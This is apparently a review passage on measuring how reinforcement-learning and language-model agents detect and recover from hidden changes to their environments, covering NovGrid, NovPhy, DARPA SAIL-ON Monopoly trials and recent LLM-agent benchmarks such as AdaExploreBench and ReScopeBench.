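The final success rates are all at least 0.92, largely because the convergence rule kept agents training until they reached 0.9, so the recovery times are more informative. After the fire, the plain transfer agent needed half as many steps to recover as the faster planning agent, a difference of about six times its standard error. This is a clear exception to Goel and colleagues' claim that the planning agents adapted faster on every change.

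The planning agents also lost less before any new learning. The axe, trading and fence changes cut their success rates by 0.38 to 0.83, and the transfer agents' by at least 0.94. A planning agent still carries out the intact steps correctly, so it probably has a better chance of getting past the broken one by accident. The fire reduced all four agents' success rates to zero.

Goel and colleagues didn't test the planning agents on the chest because those agents start learning only when a step fails, and the chest doesn't make any step fail.

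The planning agents adapted to the fire in 4,400 to 8,610 steps in the 2022 crafting study, but took at least 252,000 in the 2024 study. The PPO transfer agents differed much less (167,000 steps in 2022 and 127,200 in 2024). The later study used a different learning algorithm inside the planning agent and a more complicated task, and either could explain the difference. NovelGym's convergence rule also contributed a little, because it adds at least 19,200 steps, which is longer than most of the planning agents' recoveries in the earlier study. Recovery time therefore depends on the agent, the task and the convergence rule, and is hard to predict from the type of change alone.

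### Angry Birds with altered physics

*NovPhy* applied the trial format to a physics game in which players shoot birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It combined each of eight environment changes with each of five kinds of problem: hitting a target with one force, hitting it with several, and making an object roll, fall or slide onto it. The 40 combinations show whether an agent can handle a change such as inverted gravity in every kind of problem or only in one, such as rolling.

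Each trial had between 1 and 40 normal levels followed by 40 changed ones. Eleven agents played 40 trials of every combination, and each was reset to the same state before every trial. Three were rule-based entrants from an Angry Birds competition, and a fourth shot at random. A fifth searched for a combination of target, trajectory and delay that worked and repeated it until it failed. The other six were two neural-network designs in three versions each, one frozen after its original training, one that kept training, and one with NAPPING, an add-on for adapting to changes. The seven learning agents, including the frozen ones, were tested under given detection, meaning they were told when the levels changed. The other four had to notice the change themselves.

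The researchers also recruited 47 people, mostly with little experience of the game. The table compares them with the three versions of a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each possible shot and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each score is the share of levels passed near the end of the trial, averaged over the five kinds of problem.

| Change | Frozen | Keeps training | With NAPPING | People |
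|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig or block has a new colour | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Fan blows objects to the right | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Updraught becomes stronger | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Slingshot moves to the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Gravity is inverted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Updraught becomes a downdraught | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
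| Storm begins after the first bird | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

These results are easier to interpret than most because they include a frozen version. After the colour change, the frozen network scored 0.65 and the adapting version 0.79, so most of the adapting version's score came from robustness. After the fan appeared, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.73, so nearly all of it came from adaptation. Ordinary training raised the average by only 0.04 within 40 levels.

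The agents scored zero on these two changes because they aimed with a supplied trajectory planner that assumed normal gravity and a slingshot on the left. They had no way to correct the planner, so more practice would not have helped. People found the same two changes among the easiest.

People did better than every agent on all but one of the changes, although they had only four changed levels per trial and the agents had 40. The exception was the magnetic objects, where both NAPPING agents finished slightly above the human score, but they had not reached it by their fourth level. The comparison is uneven because each person played ten trials with different changes, so after the first they probably expected something to change, while the agents started every trial afresh.

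People outperformed the agents by even more at detection. They correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually in the first changed level, while the best agent, Datalab, averaged 45%. These agents looked for a change in their own pass rates, which is nearly useless for an agent that rarely passes a level. People also had only one to four normal levels in which to raise a false alarm, and being asked after each level whether they had noticed anything new would have alerted them to possible changes.

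Among the human players, slower detection was associated with poorer adaptation in some combinations, such as sliding an object when others were magnetic. But when the updraught grew stronger in the single-force problems, people adapted equally well whether or not they reported a change. They only needed to adjust their aim slightly, which they could do without realising that the rules had changed.

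### Attributing the drop to the change

The standard design can identify what caused a drop in performance. In NovGrid's key swap, the agent, the grid and the goal stay the same and only the working key changes, so the rule change must have caused the fall from a settled score to 0.05. Records of a deployed system could rarely support such a firm conclusion, because many things change at once.

Some of the other experiments change more than one thing. *NovPhy* adjusted the normal levels so that players could solve them without the change, and ensured that the two versions had different solutions. A fall in score between normal and changed levels therefore reflects the new layout as well as the new physics. Comparing the frozen and adapting networks avoids this problem because both faced the same changed levels. In the crafting worlds, most changes also added actions, so the transfer agents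 had to cope with these as well as new rules.

A second limit is that the experimenters chose which changes to test. *RAPid-Learn* included only changes that break the plan but still leave a solution, which are exactly the ones its method can handle. Goel and colleagues selected five of the twelve changes available in NovelGym, and *NovPhy* excluded any that a player could avoid. These choices are sensible for studying adaptation, but the selected changes are not a random sample of what might happen to an agent, so recovering from four out of five of them doesn't show that an agent can recover from 80% of changes in general.

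In several of these studies, the researchers who built the agent also chose the changes, so they may have designed the agent, even unintentionally, around the kinds of change they had in mind. Testing how an agent handles changes its developers did not anticipate requires someone else to choose the changes and keep them secret from the developers.

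## Blind evaluations with hidden changes

A developer who knows which change is coming can build an agent for that change alone. In NovGrid's key swap, the agent would need only one extra rule, which is to try the other key if one stops working. The agent would recover almost at once, but the rule would be useless if the door started to require both keys.

DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the call for proposals that launched the program, lists as one weakness of existing research that the people developing a solution also create the novelty that tests it. Holder and colleagues add that such tests misrepresent what an agent can do and that the resulting systems often fail in real use.

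### Separate teams for changes and agents

SAIL-ON divided the work among three groups. One built the test worlds and generated the changes, another built the agents, and a government team independently checked the agents and prepared a military test. According to Holder and colleagues, the programme ran from 2019 to 2023, with a firewall between its six evaluation teams and ten agent teams.

Each agent also had to work in several worlds, which made it harder for developers to tailor it to a single world. The worlds included Monopoly, Angry Birds, a Minecraft-like crafting world called Polycraft, and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. HYDRA, the planning system in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023), used one architecture for Polycraft, CartPole and Angry Birds. By the end of the programme, every agent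 had to handle three worlds and the military scenario.

The firewall hid the individual changes, but both groups of teams knew the types of change because they helped maintain a list of them. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version of the list with examples from chess.

| Type of change | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board gains extra columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening |
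| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of the capturing player's own |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

"Goals" here means the goals of other agents. Chadwick and colleagues say that changing the tested agent's own goal would defeat the purpose of the experiment, although the chess example seems to change that goal.

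### A Monopoly tournament with a hidden change

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly protocol as it stood soon after a public demonstration in late 2020. The tested agent plays a series of games against three opponents that follow fixed strategies. From a certain game onwards, the evaluators apply the same change to every game. In one example, the change arrives in the tenth of 40 games. The developers don't know when it will come, and the agent has to adapt while playing instead of retraining offline.

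The evaluators recorded the share of games the agent won before the change, after it, and towards the end of the series. The agent also sent a signal when it was confident that something had changed. Because dice affected every game, the evaluators ran several series for each change. They kept a library of about 45 to 50 changes secret and published separate examples for developers to practise on.

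Some of the examples are easy to see but hard to exploit. In ordinary Monopoly, a player must own every property of one colour before building houses on any of them. If Boardwalk, one of the two dark blue properties, gets a colour of its own, its owner can build there immediately. An agent that misses this can keep playing as before, so the change works like one of NovGrid's shortcuts. If both dark blue properties get the same new colour, the change doesn't affect play. Other changes are hard to see, such as a biased die, which becomes apparent only after many rolls.

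The evaluators graded changes as easy, medium or hard, but the grades meant different things in different worlds. In a later set of Monopoly tests, an easy new action was available at any time, while a hard one was possible only in special circumstances that the agent might have to discover. In the military scenario, Chadwick and colleagues propose missile ranges averaging 50, 55 and 60 kilometres for easy, medium and hard changes. Hard changes were therefore less visible in Monopoly but larger in the military scenario, where their size might even make them easier to detect.

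Kejriwal and Thomas say that the starting point of the change varied only within a narrow range, so the secrecy was also incomplete. If developers worked out that the change always began between games 5 and 15, they could make the agent report a change in game 16 of every series. The agent would then detect every change with no false alarms, without observing anything. Series with no change would expose this trick. Kejriwal and Thomas relied partly on good faith, expecting developers to use only what a player could observe and not to exploit quirks of the software, such as an unfamiliar label in the data.

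The evaluators also occasionally released small sets of changes they had already used, so that teams could improve their agents before the next evaluation. This helped developers but made progress harder to interpret, since an agent might do better in a later round only because its developers had learned what the evaluators tended to change.

### The cost of not noticing and the cost of not coping

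An agent that does badly after a hidden change may have failed to notice it or failed to respond well. The call for proposals asked developers what their agents would need to be told, such as what type of change might occur, that one had occurred, or whether a suspected change was real. For its perception tasks, DARPA SAIL-ON lists both system detection and given detection, in which the evaluators tell the agent that a change has occurred.

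Testing the same agent under both conditions separates two costs:

cost of not noticing = score with given detection − score with system detection

cost of not coping = attainable score − score with given detection

A control agent trained from scratch in the changed environment could provide the attainable score. Suppose this score is 0.85, and two agents each score 0.55 when they must detect the change themselves.

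| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with system detection | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Score with given detection | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Cost of not noticing | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Cost of not coping | 0.05 | 0.27 |

A better detector would greatly help agent A but barely help agent B, which needs a better way to respond.

An agent can score about the same whether or not it is told about a change, even if it never detects the change. An agent like the PPO learner in NovGrid has no use for the message because it keeps learning from reward either way, so its two scores would be equal. The evaluator therefore also needs the detection rate.

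Hiding a change from an agent can also hurt its performance through false alarms. If the agent wrongly concludes that the rules have changed and revises a correct model, it will have a worse model when the real change arrives. Hiding the change can even improve performance, if telling the agent would have led it to discard knowledge that was still correct.

The comparison requires testing the same agent in both conditions. *NovPhy* used both conditions but tested each agent in only one, so its results cannot separate the two effects. Kejriwal and Thomas describe only system detection for Monopoly.

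### What the Monopoly evaluations found

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues entered an agent that looks one step ahead and estimates the value of each resulting position from factors such as expected rent. Before any change, it won 76.5% of its games, compared with 63.6% for the next best team. An even share among four players would be 25%. The table shows the results after the hidden changes. "Rival" means the best result from a competing team.

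| Type and grade of change | Changes detected (rival) | Games won afterwards (rival) | Novelty reaction performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class, easy | 40% (20%) | 71.1% (58.4%) | 1.09 |
| New class, medium | 47% (20%) | 64.9% (61.9%) | 1.00 |
| New class, hard | 48% (24%) | 28.9% (43.2%) | 0.44 |
| Attribute, easy | 90% (80%) | 70.5% (62.3%) | 1.08 |
| Attribute, medium | 90% (90%) | 94.4% (68.5%) | 1.45 |
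| Attribute, hard | 75% (20%) | 61.5% (46.2%) | 0.95 |
| Representation, easy | 52% (3%) | 75.0% (58.4%) | 1.15 |
| Representation, medium | 32% (13%) | 78.1% (50.9%) | 1.20 |
| Representation, hard | 32% (20%) | 81.6% (67.7%) | 1.26 |

(Gopalakrishnan and colleagues print win rates, so the last column divides them by 65%, the baseline win rate that a later Monopoly paper reports. The unrounded win rates fit that baseline exactly.)

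The agent was best at detecting changed attributes, such as rents and mortgage rates, partly because the simulator reported some of these values directly. The agent only had to compare them with the values it expected.

The agent detected 48% of the hard new classes of object or action, but its win rate fell from 76.5% to 28.9%, close to an even share. No competing team detected more than 24% of these changes, yet one won 43.2% of its games. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not investigate the cause because the evaluators were still keeping the changes secret. Perhaps the agent lost mainly in the trials where it missed the change, or perhaps it noticed the change but misjudged the value of the new objects. A given-detection test, in which the evaluators tell the agent about the change, would have helped to decide between these explanations. If the win rate had returned to 70% in that test,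 poor detection would have been the main problem.

After the medium attribute changes, by contrast, the agent's win rate rose to 94.4%. The best rival also finished above its earlier level. These changes may have favoured strong players in general, in which case the rise is not evidence of adaptation.

Small differences in the table mean little because the detection percentages appear to come from samples of about 25 to 31 trials (90.32%, for example, is 28 out of 31). With 25 trials, a detection rate of 48% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap between 40% for easy new classes and 48% for hard ones.

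*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a second Monopoly agent, which many of the same researchers built later. The evaluators tested it on more than 60 hidden changes to actions, interactions and relations, in at least 600 series of 100 games. It detected every change in eight of the nine combinations of type and difficulty, and 80% of the changes in the ninth, hard changes to relations. It gave no false alarms.

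These results are much better than those of the 2021 agent, but the evaluators used different types of change, and by then the developers may have seen examples from earlier rounds. For the external test, Thai and colleagues also replaced the logic-based detector central to their paper with faster code that used the simulator. The perfect scores are therefore better evidence for the replacement than for the published method. If the code had access to information a player could not observe, the scores would also overstate how well the agent could detect a change from play.

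Thai and colleagues give two values of novelty reaction performance, M3 and M4, for each group and describe them as results from before and after the change. Multiplying these values by the baseline's 65% win rate converts them back into the agent's win rates, which average 88.6% for M3 and 88.2% for M4. If M3 was measured before the change, the agent was playing ordinary Monopoly in all nine groups, so its M3 win rates should have been similar. But they range from 79% to 98%, while M3 and M4 never differ by more than 7 percentage points within a group. With so much unexplained variation, the figures cannot show which types of change hurt the agent.

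The labels M3 and M4 may also be wrong. In DARPA SAIL-ON's documentation, they share one formula, which uses the agent's performance after the change, and the protocol has two detection conditions, in one of which the agent is told about the change. If M3 and M4 are the results for those conditions, M3 could vary because the changes differed. The nearly equal averages would mean that telling the agent made no difference, as expected if it detected almost every change itself. This is only a guess, and it contradicts the definitions that Thai and colleagues give.

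### How much of the score came from adapting

Neither external evaluation included a frozen score. Thai and colleagues came close to one in their own test, which compared their agent with a version without the components for handling novelty.

| Type of change | Win rate with novelty handling | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Relation | 81.9% | 68.5% |
| Interaction | 89.6% | 72.5% |

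Novelty handling raised the agent's win rate by 7 to 17 percentage points. The version without it still won more than 65% of its games after every type of change, which would have given it a novelty reaction performance of 1.05 to 1.18 against the external test's baseline. Most of the agent's success in this test therefore came from playing Monopoly well rather than from adapting to the changes.

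Only the internal test could isolate the effect of adaptation, but it lacked the independence of the external test, which used hidden changes. An external evaluator could isolate the effect by asking developers for a switch that turns adaptation off, then running each agent on the same hidden changes with adaptation on and with it off. The developers would not need to know what the changes were.

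### A military score that merges three abilities

In Chadwick and colleagues' fighter-jet mission, the range of the enemy missiles increases. The agent scores 1 if it destroys the ammunition store without losses, 0.5 if it aborts safely within the time limit, and 0 if it fails. Chadwick and colleagues interpret a score of 1 as accurate detection and successful characterization of the change, and 0.5 as detection with only enough understanding to justify turning back.

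The score records only the mission's outcome. Suppose one agent always aborts, while another never notices the longer range but follows a route that happens to be safe in half of its missions. Over 100 missions, they would have the following results.

| | Always aborts | Survives half the time by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stores destroyed | 0 | 50 |
| Jets lost | 0 | 50 |
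| Missions in which the agent "detected" the change | 100 | 50 |
| Missions in which it noticed anything | 0 | 0 |

A commander would consider these two agents very different, and a researcher would want to know that neither had detected the change. An agent that understood the new range perfectly but judged the mission too dangerous would also average 0.5. The scale has no score for a jet that destroys the store and is then shot down.

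Chadwick and colleagues planned to add the programme's separate measures of detection and reaction. They could learn more by also asking the agent to state the new missile range. An evaluator who recorded the agent's signal, its range estimate and the mission outcome separately could tell whether an agent that turned back was well informed or merely cautious.

### Credibility and explanation

Secret changes make a good result more convincing, because the developers cannot have prepared the agent for those particular cases. They also make a test more likely to include changes the agent handles badly. The outside team in the Monopoly evaluation chose changes that included the hard new classes that nearly eliminated the best agent's advantage, whereas *RAPid-Learn* used only changes that its method could in principle repair.

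However, secrecy makes both successes and failures harder to explain. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents peer reviewers from easily verifying results, although they consider it essential for this kind of research. Thai and colleagues suggest that their agent missed some hard relation changes because it never took the action that would have revealed them. For example, a change might affect only a player who owns all the green properties, which are expensive to collect. This explanation is plausible, but readers can't tell poor exploration from poor detection without knowing what each change was and when the agent could first have observed it.

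Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing retired changes along with the game records. Kejriwal and Thomas released some used changes to the teams and kept the rest for later tests. Evaluators who do this have to keep inventing new changes, since a library of 50 would last only five rounds if they retired ten after each.

Another approach is to include the evaluators among a paper's authors. According to Tufts University's *AI capable of handling the unexpected*, two co-authors from the University of Texas at Dallas evaluated a later agent architecture by Goel and colleagues. Holder and colleagues say this architecture was tested in Polycraft. Such evaluators can keep the changes hidden during testing and help explain the results afterwards. But they have a stake in the paper's success, so this is a weaker safeguard than evaluation by people with nothing to gain.

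The programme's general conclusions are also hard to check from outside. Holder and colleagues report that reaction performance did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that being able to characterize a change did not significantly improve adaptation. The second finding is surprising because several teams designed their agents around characterization. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a system that tries to characterize a change quickly from a few observations. Perhaps the agents characterized changes too inaccurately for the information to help, or perhaps they could adapt well enough without it. Holder and colleagues give no figures that would settle this. They also helped run the programme or took part in it, so their account, the main retrospective on the programme, is not independent.

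## Language-model agents tested through a change in mid-sequence

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, such as a search function or a booking system, and reading what they return. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, usually stay fixed during use. What the agent learns about its surroundings can therefore affect its later decisions only through its context, the text the model reads before it responds. The context may include the conversation so far, notes in a memory file and saved procedures, often called skills.

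In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 109 tasks from four environments that did not change. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time when it began each task afresh, and 49.4% when it could read the most useful selection of its earlier attempts. They scored each task before the model could learn from it, so the gain came from earlier tasks. But agents with these records often skipped inspecting the current task and verifying their work, which could hurt performance if the environment changed.

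To get a frozen score for an agent whose weights never change, the experimenter would have to restore its notes and conversation to their state at the injection point before every later task, because preventing weight updates would have no effect. Notes are easier to inspect than weights, so the experimenter can check which facts the agent has corrected. Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure recovery. AdaExploreBench tracks the agent's scores, and ReScopeBench tracks both its scores and its notes.

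### A hidden rule that changes between batches

In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to work out a hidden decision rule. In one task, the agent supervises a factory schedule. For each work order, it can keep the current sequence, rearrange it, authorise overtime or move the work elsewhere. Each order has eight numerical fields, such as the remaining labour hours, but only three affect which action is best.

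A trial has 12 batches of eight cases, and the rule changes after batch 5, 6 or 7. One relevant field stops mattering, a new one replaces it, and another field begins to have the opposite effect. Before each batch, the agent may probe up to 16 invented cases to see what each action would earn. After the batch, it learns what its choices earned, but the environment removes the cases and choices from its context, so its main evidence about the rule comes from the probes it chose.

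Nobody announces the change, but the instructions say that the rule may change, though only right after a batch, and that a much worse batch may be a sign of a change. An agent without these hints might take longer to react.

Wang and colleagues score decisions by calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best one:

calibrated accuracy = (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

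For each case, they rescale the earnings so that the worst action gets 0 and the best gets 1. *p* is the average rescaled value of the agent's choices, and *b* is the average for random choices. In one scheduling case, the four actions earned 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. An agent that chose the first would get *p* = 0.47 / 0.83 = 0.57, while *b* would be 0.40. Its calibrated accuracy on this case alone would be 28%.

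Six of the eight models scored clearly above chance before the change and lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch afterward. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The other two models had no significant drop, but only because they were already close to chance.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no model fully recovered. That is true within the trial, but only five to seven batches followed the change, so some agents might have continued to improve. The final performance level is also based on just 16 cases per trial.

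A score above chance after the change also doesn't prove that an agent adapted. The best action changed in half of the later cases, so an agent that knew the old rule perfectly and never noticed the change would still choose correctly in the other half. *CRAFT* (2026), which tests robot agents through unannounced rule changes, likewise notes that some old and new rules permit the same action, so success need not mean that the agent has learned the new rule.

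### Running the same sequence without a change

Wang and colleagues also tested seven of the models in trials where the rule stayed the same, to estimate how much of the difficulty came from the change. The table shows calibrated accuracy over whole trials and two measures discussed below.

| Model | Accuracy with the change | Accuracy without it | Probes repeated after the change | Change recognition |
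|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | Not tested | 10.3 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 7.0 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 16.0 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 0.7 | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.1 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 1.0 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 0.2 | 6.3% |

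Removing the change raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 points for the six models in the paper's main comparison and 5.3 points for all seven. The main comparison includes Llama, whose accuracy had almost no room to fall, and leaves out Gemini, so its six models differ from the six that had a measurable drop. The five models that were above chance and took the no-change test gained 7.3 points on average.

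The 6.2-point gain looks small beside a 26.9-point drop because it is averaged over all 12 batches, about half of which come before the change. If early scores were the same in both versions of the test, the gap in the later batches would be about 12 points.

GPT-6 Sol's results are harder to reconcile. It ended at least 6.9 points below its earlier level. A shortfall of that size in half of the batches would lower its overall average by about 3.5 points, but removing the change raised the average by only 0.6. Its accuracy may also have declined late in the trials without a change, or the discrepancy may be due to chance. Scores by batch for both kinds of trial would help to decide, but Wang and colleagues report them only for trials with the change.

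A no-change control is most useful when the experimenter compares it with the changed sequence batch by batch. Suppose an agent scores 60 just before the injection point and 45 at the end. If it scores 55 at the end of a matching sequence with no change, the change accounts for only 10 of the 15 lost points. The agent would have lost the other five anyway, perhaps because the context had become long or the last cases were harder. If the agent instead keeps learning in the control and reaches 70, the change lowered its final score by 25 points, which is more than the observed drop of 15.

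### Recognising the change and probing again

In AdaExploreBench, Wang and colleagues ask the agent which fields matter and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end of the trial. They compare the two answers to infer what the agent thinks has changed, rather than having it signal when it notices a change.

Every real change has three parts: a field that the rule drops, a field that it adds and a field whose effect reverses. The change-recognition score, known as F1, balances missed parts against false ones:

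F1 = 2 × correct parts / (2 × correct parts + false parts + missed parts)

In the factory example, GPT-6 Sol correctly dropped a machine's expected repair time and added the machine's forecast downtime. But it continued to report that a rising production rate called for weaker action, when the rule now required stronger action. It identified two of the three parts of the change and reported no false ones, so it scored 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8.

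This score measures how well an agent has identified the change by the end, but not when it first detected it. An agent that identified the new rule in one batch could get the same score as one that needed six. An agent that detected a change but couldn't identify it would get zero.

The score also depends on how well the agent understood the original rule. Only 24% of the answers before the change named exactly the right fields. If an agent corrects an old mistake in its second answer, the correction counts as a false change. Asking the same two questions in trials without a change would show how often this happens, but Wang and colleagues asked only at the end of those trials.

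They also count how many earlier probes an agent repeats after the change. Repeating a probe is a sensible way to check whether a rule still holds, and within individual models, agents that did so more often tended to recognise more of the change. The rank correlation was modest, at 0.37, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

The count of repeated probes is a weak sign of detection. The instructions warn of a possible change, so an agent might repeat probes as a routine check without suspecting one. They also discourage redundant probes, so an agent that does suspect a change might try new cases instead. After the factory rule changed, GPT-6 Sol probed two new cases that differed only in the production trend. These probes didn't add to the count because they weren't repeats. Their results showed that the trend's effect had reversed, but the agent failed to draw that conclusion.

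Across models, the number of repeated probes correlated with change recognition at 0.86. But models that probe more overall also have more probes to repeat. When Wang and colleagues divided the number of repeats by the number of earlier probes, the correlation fell to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant. DeepSeek repeated the most probes but recognised less of the change than Gemini.

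Forcing agents to probe before every batch did not help either. The seven models made more distinct probes, 63 on average instead of 43, but their average accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. GPT-6 Sol lost 7.9 points. Leaving completed cases in the context raised accuracy by about 10 points on average, which suggests that agents can use good evidence better than they can find it. Qwen3.8-27B instead lost 3.9 points and almost stopped repeating probes. Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on outdated evidence.

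### Keeping notes up to date

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReScopeBench, which gives agents a sequence of tasks in one simulated application, such as a cinema booking system or a hospital's appointment book. The benchmark has 18 applications, each with 16, 24 or 32 tasks, and 26 unannounced changes in total. In a file-delivery application, for example, some destination folders are replaced while the delivery policy stays the same, so a good agent would correct the folders in its notes and keep the policy. *EvoArena* (2026) also tests agents across successive versions of an environment, but Huang and colleagues check both what the agent corrects and what it keeps.

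Twenty models each ran every sequence twice. The agent kept its notes, skills and searchable records of earlier tasks in one run, while the experimenters cleared them after each task in the other. Every task began with a new conversation, and a limited budget discouraged agents from looking everything up again.

The stream without experience shows how a newcomer would do on each task. It differs from a frozen score because the agent has no old knowledge to rely on, and from a normal from-scratch control because the agent can't build up experience of the changed environment. Gemini 4 Argon, the best model, averaged 81.1 out of 100 with experience and 25.9 without it.

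Huang and colleagues use three measures of the response to a change, all from the stream with experience:

- **Drift-onset performance** is the average score on the first task that each change affects. It includes any adaptation during that task, so it may be higher than a frozen score.
- **Update coverage** is the percentage of new facts that are correct in the agent's notes after that task.
- **Recovery timeliness** reflects how soon the notes contain all the new facts together with every older fact that the agent had right and that is still true.

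The formula for recovery timeliness is

100 × (*L* − *τ* + 1) / *L*

*L* is the number of tasks from the first one affected by a change up to the next change or the end of the sequence. The agent's notes are first complete after the *τ*-th of these tasks. If a change takes effect at task 9 and the next at task 17, *L* = 8. An agent whose notes are first complete after task 11 has *τ* = 3 and scores 100 × (8 − 3 + 1) / 8 = 75. An agent whose notes are never complete scores 0, so the average includes failures.

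Recovery timeliness, like Shaker and Hüllermeier's measure, depends on the length of the test. An agent that completes its notes after three tasks would score 83 in the backup application, where 12 tasks remain when the change takes effect, but 50 in the supply-chain application, where four remain. The score is therefore suitable for comparing models on the same sequences, but not for comparing changes that leave different numbers of tasks.

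| Model | Average score with experience | Drift-onset performance | Update coverage | Recovery timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.5 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 | 59.2 |

The models rank differently on how promptly they update their notes and how soon they recover. GPT-6 Astra is second of the 20 in recovery timeliness but tenth in update coverage, while Gemini 3.8 Flash is second in update coverage but ninth in recovery timeliness. The ranks exaggerate some differences, since these two models differ by only about four points in update coverage and each model went through each stream only once. The contrast is clearer between GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-27B, which corrected almost the same share of their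 notes after the first affected task, although Astra's recovery timeliness was 15 points higher.

GPT-6 Astra also judged the notes, including its own. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with about 99% of its decisions. Huang and colleagues point out that this agreement shows consistency rather than accuracy, and both judges come from the same company.

### Correct notes and successful actions

Recovery timeliness measures when an agent's notes are first complete, even if they later become incomplete. Huang and colleagues followed 1,520 sets of completed notes for two more tasks and found that 10.3% became incomplete again at least once.

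Agents can also fail when their notes are complete. In a clinical-records task that came before any change, four models had all the information they needed to make four corrections. Claude Opus 5.5 made all four using eight units of its 17-unit budget. GPT-5.4 used 15 units rechecking three records and had enough left for only one correction. In a separate evaluation of memory systems, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them.

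Experimenters therefore need to measure knowledge and behaviour separately. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this by testing whether a model recognises that a stored belief is outdated, whether it rejects a question that assumes the old belief, and whether it applies the new information without a reminder.

Huang and colleagues measure behavioural recovery by the performance advantage, which is an agent's score with experience minus its score without it on the same task. Structural changes, such as new folder locations, reduced this advantage by 35.98 points from just before the change to the first affected task. Changes to the tools needed for a job reduced it by 36.63 points. By the fourth affected task, the advantage was 0.16 points below its pre-change level after structural changes, but still 8.69 points below after tool changes.

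Measuring only the initial drop would have missed this difference. However, the difference is weak evidence that tool changes are harder to recover from in general, because the structural results come from four applications and the tool results from only two, course registration and purchasing. Something else about those two applications could explain the slower recovery.

### Separating recovery from other effects

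Scores can rise after a change because the later tasks are easier. In applications with three changes, the average score over the first four affected tasks was 68.6 after the first change, 70.5 after the second and 72.5 after the third. Huang and colleagues caution against concluding from this rise that agents became better at recovering, because the tasks and the changes differed.

Subtracting an agent's score without experience partly corrects for differences in task difficulty, since an easier task should raise that score too. The correction fails if that score is close to zero on both tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, averaged 0.09 out of 100 without experience, so its score could hardly reflect a modest difference in difficulty. Running the same tasks in the same order without a change would be a better control. Experimenters could also vary the order between runs, so that each task sometimes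 comes soon after the change and sometimes later.

Agents may also update their notes late because the evidence arrives late. Huang and colleagues examined 122 outdated facts in the file-delivery application, counting each fact separately for each model.

| State of the replacement fact | After the first affected task | After the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the notes | 13 | 92 |
| Seen but never recorded correctly | 8 | 12 |
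| Recorded correctly, then lost | 0 | 14 |
| Not yet looked up | 101 | 4 |

After the first task, agents had not yet looked up most of the new facts, so poor note-keeping explains little of the low score. By the fourth task, they had seen 26 of the 30 facts they still had wrong, so poor note-keeping explains most of the remaining errors. They might also have learned some facts in ways this count missed, such as from records of earlier tasks. As with detection delay, an experimenter can separate slow discovery from slow updating by also counting from when the agent first sees the evidence.

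Update coverage and recovery timeliness can both count learning a fact for the first time as revision. An agent that never knew the old folder gets the same credit for recording the new one as an agent that had to correct its notes. To isolate revision, Huang and colleagues selected 487 cases in which the agent had previously recorded the old version of every changed fact correctly. In these cases, agents preserved valid knowledge much better than they replaced outdated knowledge. On average, 21.5% of the replacements were correct after the first affected task and 64.6% after the fourth, while 88% to 91% of the facts that were still true remained correct. The cases are less suitable for ranking models because they cover only 11 of the 26 changes and their selection depends on what each model had already learned.

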